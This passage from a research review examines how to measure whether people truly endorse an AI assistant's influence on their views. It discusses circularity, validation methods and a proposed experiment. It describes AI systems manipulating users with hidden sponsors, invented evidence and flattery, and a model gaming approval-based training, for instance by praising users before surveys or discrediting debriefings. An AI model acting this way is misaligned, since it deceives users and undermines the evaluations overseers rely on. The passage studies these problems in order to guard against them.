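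On its own, this constraint does nothing to prevent circularity. The persuaded Dana gives the campaign 12 points and would give four weeks of neutral answers 0, so she has no regrets and the campaign passes. The assistant can meet the constraint by treating her well or by turning her into someone who doesn't mind being treated badly. Kanwal and Tran mention that developers could require endorsement over a period instead of at a single moment, but the persuaded Dana would approve throughout that period too.

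The other four constraints offer some protection.

| Constraint | What it requires | What it could catch | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inner coherence | Immediate wants, goals, identity and values don't conflict too much | A campaign that leaves Dana torn | A change so thorough that no conflict remains |
| Bounded influence | Preferences stay close to where they would have gone under a baseline policy | A large change that the final Dana loves | Harm in the baseline itself |
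| Epistemic integrity | Errors in the factual beliefs behind a preference don't grow | The invented nurse | Pressure on her values |
| Empowerment under uncertainty | The system keeps people's options open when it is unsure what they want | A commitment that Dana can't undo | A change that leaves her options open but alters which she wants |

Bounded influence addresses the circularity most directly, because it limits how far the assistant can change the person doing the judging. It caps both the gap between her view and her baseline at any one time and the sum of those gaps over time. Suppose Dana would have stayed at 50 without the assistant, and it moves her up by 5 points a week for four weeks. The weekly gaps are 5, 10, 15 and 20, which add up to 50. If the cap on the sum is 40, the assistant has exceeded it, however much Dana likes the change.

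In this sum, a single 5-point change that lasts ten weeks also adds up to 50, so the constraint penalizes good changes more the longer they last. And because the formula compares average preferences, an assistant equally likely to move Dana up or down by 20 points would appear to have no influence.

Kanwal and Tran leave open which baseline and limits to use and how to measure distance. They acknowledge that a baseline of no intervention is a poor standard when someone's existing preferences reflect addiction or discrimination. They suggest that in education the baseline might be a human tutor.

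### Rewarding a system for approval

Once researchers can measure endorsement, developers may want to train models to increase it. Suppose 60 out of 100 users say they stand by the changes an assistant caused. Suppose also that better arguments would raise this to 65, while praising users for their open minds just before the survey would raise it to 80. Training would reinforce the praise much more strongly than the better arguments, even though the praise doesn't improve the changes.

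Carroll and colleagues see a similar incentive in standard training on human ratings, which they compare to judging by the final self. Raters evaluate a response after reading it, so a model can get higher ratings by flattering them, sounding authoritative or hiding information. A model could also learn to use different tactics on different people. The models in simulations by Williams and colleagues did this, singling out the few susceptible users.

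Adding a debriefing before the survey wouldn't remove this incentive. The assistant might learn to tell Dana during the conversation that researchers like to make ordinary persuasion sound sinister. She would then discount the debriefing and approve.

It is safer to keep endorsement ratings out of training and use them only to check finished models. Even then, a developer who tests twenty models and releases the one with the highest rating may be selecting the one best at winning approval.

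### Ways out and their costs

Methods that rely on the earlier self's judgment, such as hypothetical prior consent, can keep a person from growing. Carroll and colleagues imagine a therapy chatbot that serves the initial preferences of a user called Charlie. If Charlie starts out endorsing unhealthy patterns of thought, the chatbot will encourage them, even if he would have come to question them on his own.

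Asking people along the way is a compromise. Ashton and Franklin suggest that a recommender system could show users the preferences it has inferred, so they can reject a preference before the system builds on it. This would catch sudden changes. But a long series of small changes, each of which Dana approves, could still leave her with preferences she would have rejected at the start.

A judge the assistant never influenced, such as an outside assessor or a similar voter, doesn't share Dana's values. Carroll and colleagues examine another objective that relies on the selves a person would have become without the AI. Somebody would have to estimate those selves, and an AI following this objective wouldn't aim to help people improve beyond them.

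Developers could instead limit an assistant's methods, for example by banning invented people and hidden sponsors. Dana's approval plays no part in this, so it avoids the circularity but doesn't measure endorsement. Rules about manner are also hard to enforce, since developers can more easily check whether an assistant named its sponsor than whether it was fair. *Faithful Where It Can Be Checked* (Nepal, Soh and colleagues, 2027) audited conversations in which OpenAI's GPT-4o helped people reflect on their careers. In the larger of two studies, 72% of its replies kept to a two-sentence limit. The instructions also told it not to be overly agreeable and to ask gently challenging questions, but it praised or reassured people in 52% of its turns and challenged them in 1.2%.

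Dana could also reflect without the assistant for a while. This would help if the assistant's influence fades when the conversation ends, but the moral judgments that Teng and colleagues changed were still different two weeks later.

Researchers could count an influence as endorsed only if it passes several tests, so a manipulator would have to get past all of them. As with agreement among selves, many good influences would fail at least one test. The tests would also have to differ in what they rely on, because if the assistant changed Dana's values, that one change could lead her to approve both today and next month.

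### A reflection aid is also an influence

Researchers might use a second AI to help Dana reflect by asking questions without giving advice. But this AI can also change the judgment it is supposed to clarify.

Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026), in *Deflecting the Value Compass*, had 200 American adults write advice about three real dilemmas, such as whether to take a better job in another city when a partner prefers to stay. After each dilemma, participants answered a questionnaire about their own values. For the second dilemma, 150 of them first talked to ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, which was instructed to act as a "thinking partner" and not to advocate values or recommend a decision. The other 50 read a fixed AI-written summary of the considerations.

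People who had a conversation gave more weight to personal interests relative to social ones than people who read the summary, by 0.31 to 0.43 points on a six-point scale. The difference had almost vanished by the third dilemma, which nobody discussed with an AI. People's ratings of the AI didn't predict how far they moved. The conversations took nearly four minutes longer than the reading, so extra time to think may explain part of the shift. Still, if Dana reflected with such an AI and researchers immediately asked whether she endorses paying for other people's buses, her answer might be more self-interested than usual.

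*Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (Li, Qian and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger experiment, in which 1,173 Americans prepared for a group discussion of a policy, such as work requirements for Medicaid. Each person spent seven minutes talking to a neutral AI that asked reflective questions, answering similar questions in writing, or watching an unrelated video. Everyone rated the policy on a seven-point scale before and after preparing, and again after the discussion.

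| Preparation | Changed their rating while preparing | Switched between support, neutrality and opposition while preparing | Average total change after the discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Talking to the AI | 30.1% | 13.8% | 0.73 points |
| Writing | 23.0% | 7.4% | 0.76 points |
| Watching a video | 17.4% | 6.4% | 0.79 points |

Li and colleagues say that the early changes could reflect either careful thought or unwanted steering. They doubt that the AI systematically steered people, because the total change was about the same size in all three groups. The direction of the change didn't differ between the groups either, which supports their view. But researchers who ask about endorsement right after a reflection exercise would be asking when the groups differed most.

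Reflecting without an AI also influenced people. Those who wrote down their thoughts ended up with slightly more extreme positions than those who watched the video, and felt they understood the policy less well.

The career conversations show another way that a reflection aid can affect the answer. Nepal and colleagues followed up a randomized trial that compared GPT-4o with a written form asking nearly the same questions. In the larger study, people who talked to GPT-4o ended up slightly less committed to their career plans and slightly more doubtful. When someone didn't choose between options, GPT-4o almost always asked again. People then made a commitment in just over half of these exchanges, but they worded it less firmly than their other commitments. Those who received more demands to decide also reported more doubt at the end of the study. This correlation doesn't show that the demands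 caused the doubt, since hesitant people would receive more of them anyway.

If Dana says she doesn't know whether she endorses the change, an AI interviewer that keeps asking could lead her to give a weak yes. Researchers should record "I don't know" as an answer. They could also randomly assign people to reflect with an AI, on paper, or with a friend, then check whether endorsement rates differ by method.

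### Is the circle vicious?

Outside influences shape everyone's standards, and they had shaped Dana's long before this conversation, so we should ask how much this assistant changed the standards she now uses to judge it.

Researchers can test whether the conversation changed people's standards by asking about a case the assistant never discussed. They would randomly assign people to talk about the bus tax with the persuasive assistant or cooking with a neutral one, then ask everyone how acceptable it is, from 1 to 7, for a mattress company to run an assistant that hides its sponsor. If both groups average 3, the tax conversation probably didn't change that standard, so the first group's approval of their own assistant deserves more weight. If the tax group averages 4.5, the conversation has made them more tolerant of hidden sponsors, and their approval deserves less weight. The averages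 wouldn't show whether Dana's own standard had changed.

For a ten-minute conversation, the circularity mostly limits how certain researchers can be, because Dana still has most of her old values and other sources of information, and either could lead her to object. Her disapproval would also be more informative than her approval. In the example of fair and manipulative conversations, 60% of disapprovals are still of the manipulative ones, even after standards have softened.

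The circularity becomes a more serious problem as an influence replaces more of the values a person would use to judge it. Beth no longer has any of the competing values that might have led her to object. Sharma and colleagues warn that people may not recognize distorted values for years, just as some people realize only much later that they lost themselves in a relationship. A control group also requires people the influence hasn't reached. If nearly everyone in Dana's city had used the same assistant for ten years, researchers would have to compare their standards with records from before they started using it, if such records existed.

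## Where do the measures agree and where do they conflict?

Two measures can agree without confirming each other. For example, Dana may approve both today and next month because her standards have changed. Psychologists use the term "convergent validity" for how closely different measures of the same thing agree, and they have a standard method for checking whether that agreement is meaningful.

### Crossing traits with methods

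*Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix* (Campbell and Fiske, 1959) treats every test score as reflecting both the trait researchers want to measure and the method they use. To separate the two, researchers measure at least two traits with at least two methods and put all the correlations between the scores in one table.

For Dana's city, the traits could be approval of one's new view and approval of the process. One method could be a questionnaire after the debriefing. The other could be two choices about money, which are how much of ten dollars people give to the campaign for the tax and how little they would pay to switch to an assistant without a hidden instruction. The correlations below are invented.

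| | View, questionnaire | Process, questionnaire | View, money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Process, questionnaire | 0.60 | | |
| View, money | 0.35 | 0.15 | |
| Process, money | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.25 |

Campbell and Fiske propose four checks:

1. Different methods of measuring the same trait should correlate clearly above zero. Here they do, at 0.35 for the view and 0.30 for the process.
2. Those correlations should be higher than the ones between measures that share neither trait nor method. They are, since the latter are 0.15 and 0.10.
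3. They should also be higher than the correlations between different traits measured by the same method. The questionnaire fails this check, because its two questions correlate at 0.60.
4. With three or more traits, the same traits should go together whichever method researchers use.

The first check tests convergent validity, and the others test whether the measures distinguish different traits. In this example, people's answers about the view predict their answers about the process better than they predict what people do with their money. Many people may be answering both questions based on one general feeling about the assistant.

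In real studies, measures of different traits that use the same method often correlate more strongly than measures of the same trait that use different methods. In a study of schoolchildren that Campbell and Fiske reanalyzed, classmates' ratings of courtesy and honesty correlated at 0.74, but their ratings of courtesy correlated at only 0.13 with a word-association test of courtesy. In another study, people's attitudes toward their father and toward their boss correlated at 0.64 when both were measured by interview. On its own, this would have looked like evidence of a general attitude toward authority, but the interview measure of attitudes toward the boss correlated at −0.10 with a checklist measure of the same thing.

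### Two questionnaires in one sitting

Agreement between answers within a single questionnaire is hard to interpret. After an AI had tried to persuade them, participants in *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026) rated whether it had seemed sincere, whether it had mentioned downsides and whether they had enough information to decide. Their answers were fairly consistent with one another, with a Cronbach's alpha of 0.83 (1 is the maximum). This could mean that the questions all measured how ethical the persuasion was, or that people who liked the AI chose high numbers throughout.

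Podsakoff, Podsakoff and colleagues (2024), in *Common Method Bias*, summarize seven analyses of how much the method contributes to scores, mostly in psychology and business research. On average, the trait accounted for 41% of the variation and the method for 24%, with random error making up most of the rest. Suppose Dana's questions have the same proportions, and everything on one questionnaire shares the same method effect. Then we would expect these correlations:

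- 0.65 between two questions about the same trait on one questionnaire (0.41 + 0.24);
- 0.41 between measures of the same trait that use unrelated methods;
- 0.24 between questions about two unrelated traits on one questionnaire.

Researchers shouldn't simply subtract 0.24 from every correlation, though. *Method Variance in Organizational Research* (2006) argues that a shared method doesn't automatically inflate correlations, and Podsakoff and colleagues accept that it can also lower them.

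The most popular remedies for common method variance are to collect the measures at different times or from different people, according to Rubenstein, Kammeyer-Mueller and colleagues (2025), in *On the efficacy of psychological separation to address common method variance*. Delayed re-evaluation separates the measures in time, and an outside assessor provides a measure from a different person. But people learn and forget things during a delay, so a lower correlation a month later could reflect real changes of mind as well as less common method variance.

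### How noise hides agreement

Measures can also disagree just because each of them is imprecise. A measure's reliability is the share of the variation in its scores that comes from real differences between people rather than random error. If the errors in two measures are independent, then:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of the first × reliability of the second)

Noise alone can make two measures seem to conflict seriously. Suppose the post-debrief question has a reliability of 0.6 and a single outside rater's judgment has a reliability of 0.5. Even if both measured exactly the same thing, they would correlate at only √(0.6 × 0.5), or about 0.55. If the scores followed a bell curve and researchers split each measure at its median, about 32% of people would be in the upper half on one measure and the lower half on the other.

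Researchers can also use the formula to estimate the true correlation from the observed one. For these two measures, an observed correlation of 0.33 would imply a true correlation of about 0.60. It would be better still to average the judgments of four raters whose errors are independent, which would raise the reliability of the outside judgment from 0.5 to 0.8 and the highest correlation researchers could expect from 0.55 to 0.69.

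The correction depends on a good estimate of reliability. If Dana repeats an answer because she remembers giving it, the question will seem more reliable than it is, and the corrected correlation will be too low. In the book experiment, readers made a single yes-or-no choice after the debriefing, so we don't know how many would have chosen differently the next day.

### Helpful ratings for harmful advice

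*Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial that compared people's ratings of an AI with how well they chose after talking to it. The 233 participants considered imaginary situations in which they had to choose either a product or a way of coping with an emotional problem. Each situation had one good option and three harmful ones, such as a product with excessive features or blaming oneself for a conflict. Participants rated the options before and after talking to one of three AI agents. One was neutral, one had a hidden goal of promoting a harmful option, and one had the same kind of goal plus a list of psychological tactics.

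| Agent | Moved to a harmful option, financial | Called the agent helpful, financial | Moved to a harmful option, emotional | Called the agent helpful, emotional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 28.3% | 97.5% | 12.8% | 87.1% |
| Hidden goal | 61.4% | 86.8% | 42.3% | 86.4% |
| Hidden goal and tactics | 59.6% | 78.9% | 41.5% | 75.6% |

The paper's abstract gives slightly different financial figures for the first two agents (35.8% and 62.3%), but the pattern is the same.

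Sabour and colleagues' description of the helpfulness ratings as comparable is fair for the emotional situations when the agent had only a hidden goal. In the financial situations, though, the agent that used tactics scored 19 points below the neutral one. Without being asked about ulterior motives, 28.9% of the people who discussed a purchase with the agent that used tactics mentioned signs of them, compared with nobody in the neutral group. So manipulation did affect the ratings, but weakly. With roughly 40 people per group, the smaller differences could easily be chance.

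These are also group figures, so they don't show whether the people who moved to harmful options were the same people who praised the agent. The researchers decided which options were harmful, which is reasonable for a fictional product, but some participants may sincerely have thought venting was a good way to deal with an emotional problem.

People can also approve of advice that doesn't change their behavior. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026), participants rated an AI's advice as more convincing than a human's by about 0.9 standard deviations, a large difference. But neither kind of advice changed what they did when money was at stake.

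### What users and outsiders think of flattering AI

The 2026 version of *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, published in *Science*, reports three experiments with 2,405 participants. In two, people imagined being someone whom users of an online forum had judged to be in the wrong in a conflict, then read a reply that either took that person's side or agreed with the forum. In the third, people discussed a real conflict of their own with a flattering or a more critical AI. Across the experiments, people rated flattering replies about 9% to 15% higher in quality and were more convinced that they were in the right after receiving them. In messages to the other person in the conflict, 50% apologized or admitted fault after flattering replies, compared with 75% after the other replies.

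Users therefore preferred replies that contradicted the outsiders' verdict. But the outsiders on the forum had judged the person's behavior, not the AI's influence on that person. Someone could think Dana was wrong to shout at her sister and still see nothing illegitimate about an AI comforting Dana.

*Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) compared approval with accuracy by testing four versions of one model. The ordinary version had no extra instructions, and the others were told to put accuracy above agreement, to be mildly flattering, or to be strongly flattering. On a standard test in which a simulated user kept pushing for a wrong answer, the accuracy-focused version ended up right 81.9% of the time, the ordinary version 59.6%, and the strongly flattering version 8.7%. When 200 people discussed policy questions with these versions, those who had the accuracy-focused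 version were less satisfied than those who had the ordinary one (3.76 compared with 4.41 out of 5) and trusted it less (3.73 compared with 4.26).

The accuracy scores came from different conversations than the ratings, so the ratings don't show that people prefer wrong answers. The instructions changed both the model's tone and how often it agreed, so people may have disliked only the way it disagreed. Neither flattering version was rated significantly higher than the ordinary one, perhaps because the ordinary one was already quite agreeable.

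Outsiders seem to agree with each other about what counts as flattery. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) had a language model rate how flattering the AI was in 10,019 conversations, and its ratings correlated highly with those of human assistants who checked a random subset. But because the model and the assistants answered the same questions about the same transcripts, their agreement is closer to reliability than validity by Campbell and Fiske's definitions. No study appears to have asked both users and outsiders whether the AI's influence was fair in the same flattering conversations.

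### Enjoying a conversation and wanting another

*AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, an August 2026 study, compares people's ratings of an experience with their later preferences. Participants said whether they would rather talk to an AI or a human stranger, and the researchers then randomly assigned them to talk to one or the other for five minutes.

People who had wanted an AI rated it above a human partner on empathy, enjoyment and satisfaction. People who had wanted a human but got an AI didn't rate it higher on empathy or enjoyment, though they were somewhat more satisfied than people with human partners. Yet they were more likely to choose an AI next time than people who had wanted a human and got one. Overall, 70.1% of those assigned to an AI chose one for the future, compared with 45.5% of those assigned to a human.

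One explanation is that people learned something, since those who had wanted a human came away thinking AI was much more supportive than they had expected. Disappointment may also have contributed, because people who wanted a human and got one reported less support than they had expected. Either could change someone's next choice even if they didn't especially enjoy the AI conversation.

The preference also changed over a longer period. Among 981 people who talked to ChatGPT daily for four weeks, the share who would discuss personal issues with an AI rose from 25.4% to 31.9%, while the share who would discuss them with a human fell from 82.1% to 76.5%. The share choosing AI rose by 11.6 percentage points among people assigned personal topics but not among those assigned impersonal ones.

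Experience and preference agreed more closely in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026). Its 1,364 participants either discussed personal topics with an AI for three weeks or were in a group without AI. The gap between people's inclination to seek advice from AI and from close friends and family was 0.37 points smaller on a seven-point scale with a flattering AI than with a neutral one. Feeling understood by the AI statistically accounted for 59% of that difference. But people reported both the feeling and the preference themselves, which could explain part of the link.

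The emotional-support study also compared users' ratings of the AI's empathy with a language model's ratings of its messages. People who had chosen an AI rated it as more empathetic than people who had wanted a human did, but the model's ratings did not differ between the two groups. Users were rating how it felt to receive the messages, which is different from rating the messages themselves.

### Where pairs of measures conflict

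| Pair of measures | What disagreement looks like | Reported case | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction and post-debrief endorsement | Satisfied users give up what they chose | Readers in the study by Salvi and colleagues preferred the chatbots to the search page, but their keep rates fell more after the debriefing | New information, and a question about the book instead of the experience |
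| Immediate rating and delayed re-evaluation | Ratings fall after people see the outcome | Shoppers in Liang and colleagues' simulated store lowered one chatbot's rating from 3.74 to 2.65 | New information |
| Regret and truth | People keep a false belief without regret | Sharma and colleagues found that most users who had adopted false beliefs kept them | The belief hides the mistake |
| Approval and truth | People praise a conversation that misled them | In Costello and colleagues' first experiment, people rated arguments for conspiracy theories above arguments against them | Missing information |
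| Prior consent and general acceptability | People disapprove of a technique but would take part | Jungherr and Rauchfleisch found AI outreach less acceptable than human outreach, but people were equally willing to take part | Different questions |
| Prior choice and later preference | People who declined an AI choose one later | Some people in the emotional-support study wanted a human, got an AI and then preferred AI | Learning or changed standards |
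| Informed counterfactual judgment and user ratings | Users rate models differently although their influence is similar | Hewitt and colleagues' participants gave GPT-5 low scores, but it moved opinions much as the other models did | Different questions |
| Outside assessor and satisfaction | An assessor finds manipulative tactics that users don't seem to mind | Akbulut and colleagues' participants found a model with many more manipulative cues just as helpful | Users missed the cues or didn't mind them |
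| Outside assessor and belief change | Manipulative conversations don't move people further | In *The Hidden Puppet Master*, most manipulation scores hardly correlated with belief change | Noise, and tactics that don't always work |

### Noise, different questions or different standards

Suppose Dana says after the debriefing that she minds how the assistant argued, but an outside assessor predicted that she wouldn't. The researchers can work through the possible explanations in order:

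1. Ask both of them again. If Dana changes her answer the next day for no apparent reason, the disagreement may be noise.
2. Make sure that both are judging the same thing. Dana may be thinking of the hidden instruction, while the assessor was thinking of her new view.
3. Give both the same facts. The assessor may not know that Dana has a sister who works as a nurse, and Dana may not know that the nurse in the story was invented.
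4. If they still disagree, they probably have different standards.

The same steps apply when Dana disagrees with herself. Suppose that in January she reads an exact description of an assistant with a hidden sponsor and says twice that she would refuse to talk to it. In March, after talking to it and being fully debriefed, she says twice that she has no objection to it. Both times she judged the same practice with the same facts and gave a stable answer. Which answer should count depends on whether the earlier or the later Dana has authority over the matter. Theories of autonomy differ on this, and a better questionnaire wouldn't settle it.

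Few of the reported conflicts clearly reflect a change in what people value. Most might disappear if people had the same information and answered the same question. The emotional-support study is the most plausible exception, because some people may have come to value different things in a conversation, but the study would first have to rule out simple learning as the explanation.

### A study that would compare all four

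No published study seems to have tested how four judgments of the same AI influence correlate: people's prior consent, their judgment after a debrief, their later judgment and outsiders' judgment. The book experiment comes closest, because it took several measures on the same readers, including how well they could identify the sponsored titles. Among readers who noticed the persuasive chatbot's bias, 80% of the titles they named as sponsored really were. But the experiment didn't include questions about prior consent, a later follow-up or outsiders' judgments of whether the steering was fair.

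A combined study could recruit 2,800 people in cities that are considering a bus tax but have no vote coming up, so that false claims couldn't affect a result. It would randomly assign 700 people to each of four versions of the assistant:

- an honest persuader with a hidden instruction to argue for the tax using only accurate claims;
- a deceptive persuader with the same instruction, which also invents a university study and a nurse;
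- a balanced assistant that presents both sides;
- a neutral assistant that discusses only cooking.

The study would run as follows:

1. Four weeks before the conversation, participants rate their support for the tax and write down their reasons. They also say which of ten influence techniques they would accept, including hidden sponsorship and invented evidence, and whether they'd be content to become more favorable to the tax. In each group, 100 people skip these consent questions, to test whether they put people on guard.
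2. Participants talk to the assistant for ten minutes and rate the tax again.
3. The researchers debrief everyone immediately and correct any false claims. They ask separately whether people stand by their present view and whether they object to how the assistant behaved. Another 100 people per group don't answer until the follow-up, to test whether an early answer affects a later one.
4. Two days later, a random fifth of those who answered do so again, so that the researchers can estimate reliability.
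5. After a month, everyone answers the same questions.
6. Five outside raters, including both supporters and opponents of the tax, read each transcript and the assistant's instructions. They predict the person's answers to both questions and say separately whether the influence was fair.

After a much longer delay, many people would have little change left to judge. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), only 14% of the AI's effect on attitudes remained when the researchers contacted people again, typically after ten months.

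The cooking group would be the control group. In each group, 500 people would answer every question. If a fifth of them dropped out, 400 would remain, enough to estimate a correlation to within about 0.10. The researchers should calculate the correlations separately for each group, because differences between the assistants could otherwise create correlations that don't exist within any group.

With two questions and four methods, each group would have eight measures and 28 pairwise correlations. Twelve of these would be between answers to the same question from different methods, and they are the best evidence of whether the proxies measure the same thing.

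| Result | What it would mean |
|---|---|
| Different methods agree about each question, and better than answers to different questions do | The proxies share something specific to that question, so researchers could often use the cheapest one |
| Answers about the view and the process agree within each method, but methods disagree | The answers mostly reflect a general mood or way of responding |
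| Post-debrief and delayed answers agree with each other but not with prior consent or outsiders | People's approval is stable, but the conversation may have changed their standards or taught them something |
| Prior consent and outside judgments agree with each other but not with later answers | The influence may have changed people's standards, or people may know things about themselves that outsiders don't |
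| Every measure is reliable, but the methods hardly correlate | There may be no single thing to call endorsement, so researchers should report each measure separately |
| The measures are unreliable and hardly correlate | The study can't tell whether the proxies measure the same thing |

If the outside raters agreed with people's post-debrief or delayed answers, that would be stronger evidence than agreement between those two sets of answers, because the raters are a different source and haven't had the conversation.

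Even strong agreement between the measures wouldn't show that they are right. The researchers should also check whether people object more to the deceptive assistant than to the balanced one. If post-debrief and delayed answers correlate at 0.8 but people approve equally of both assistants, the answers are consistent but don't distinguish honest influence from deception.
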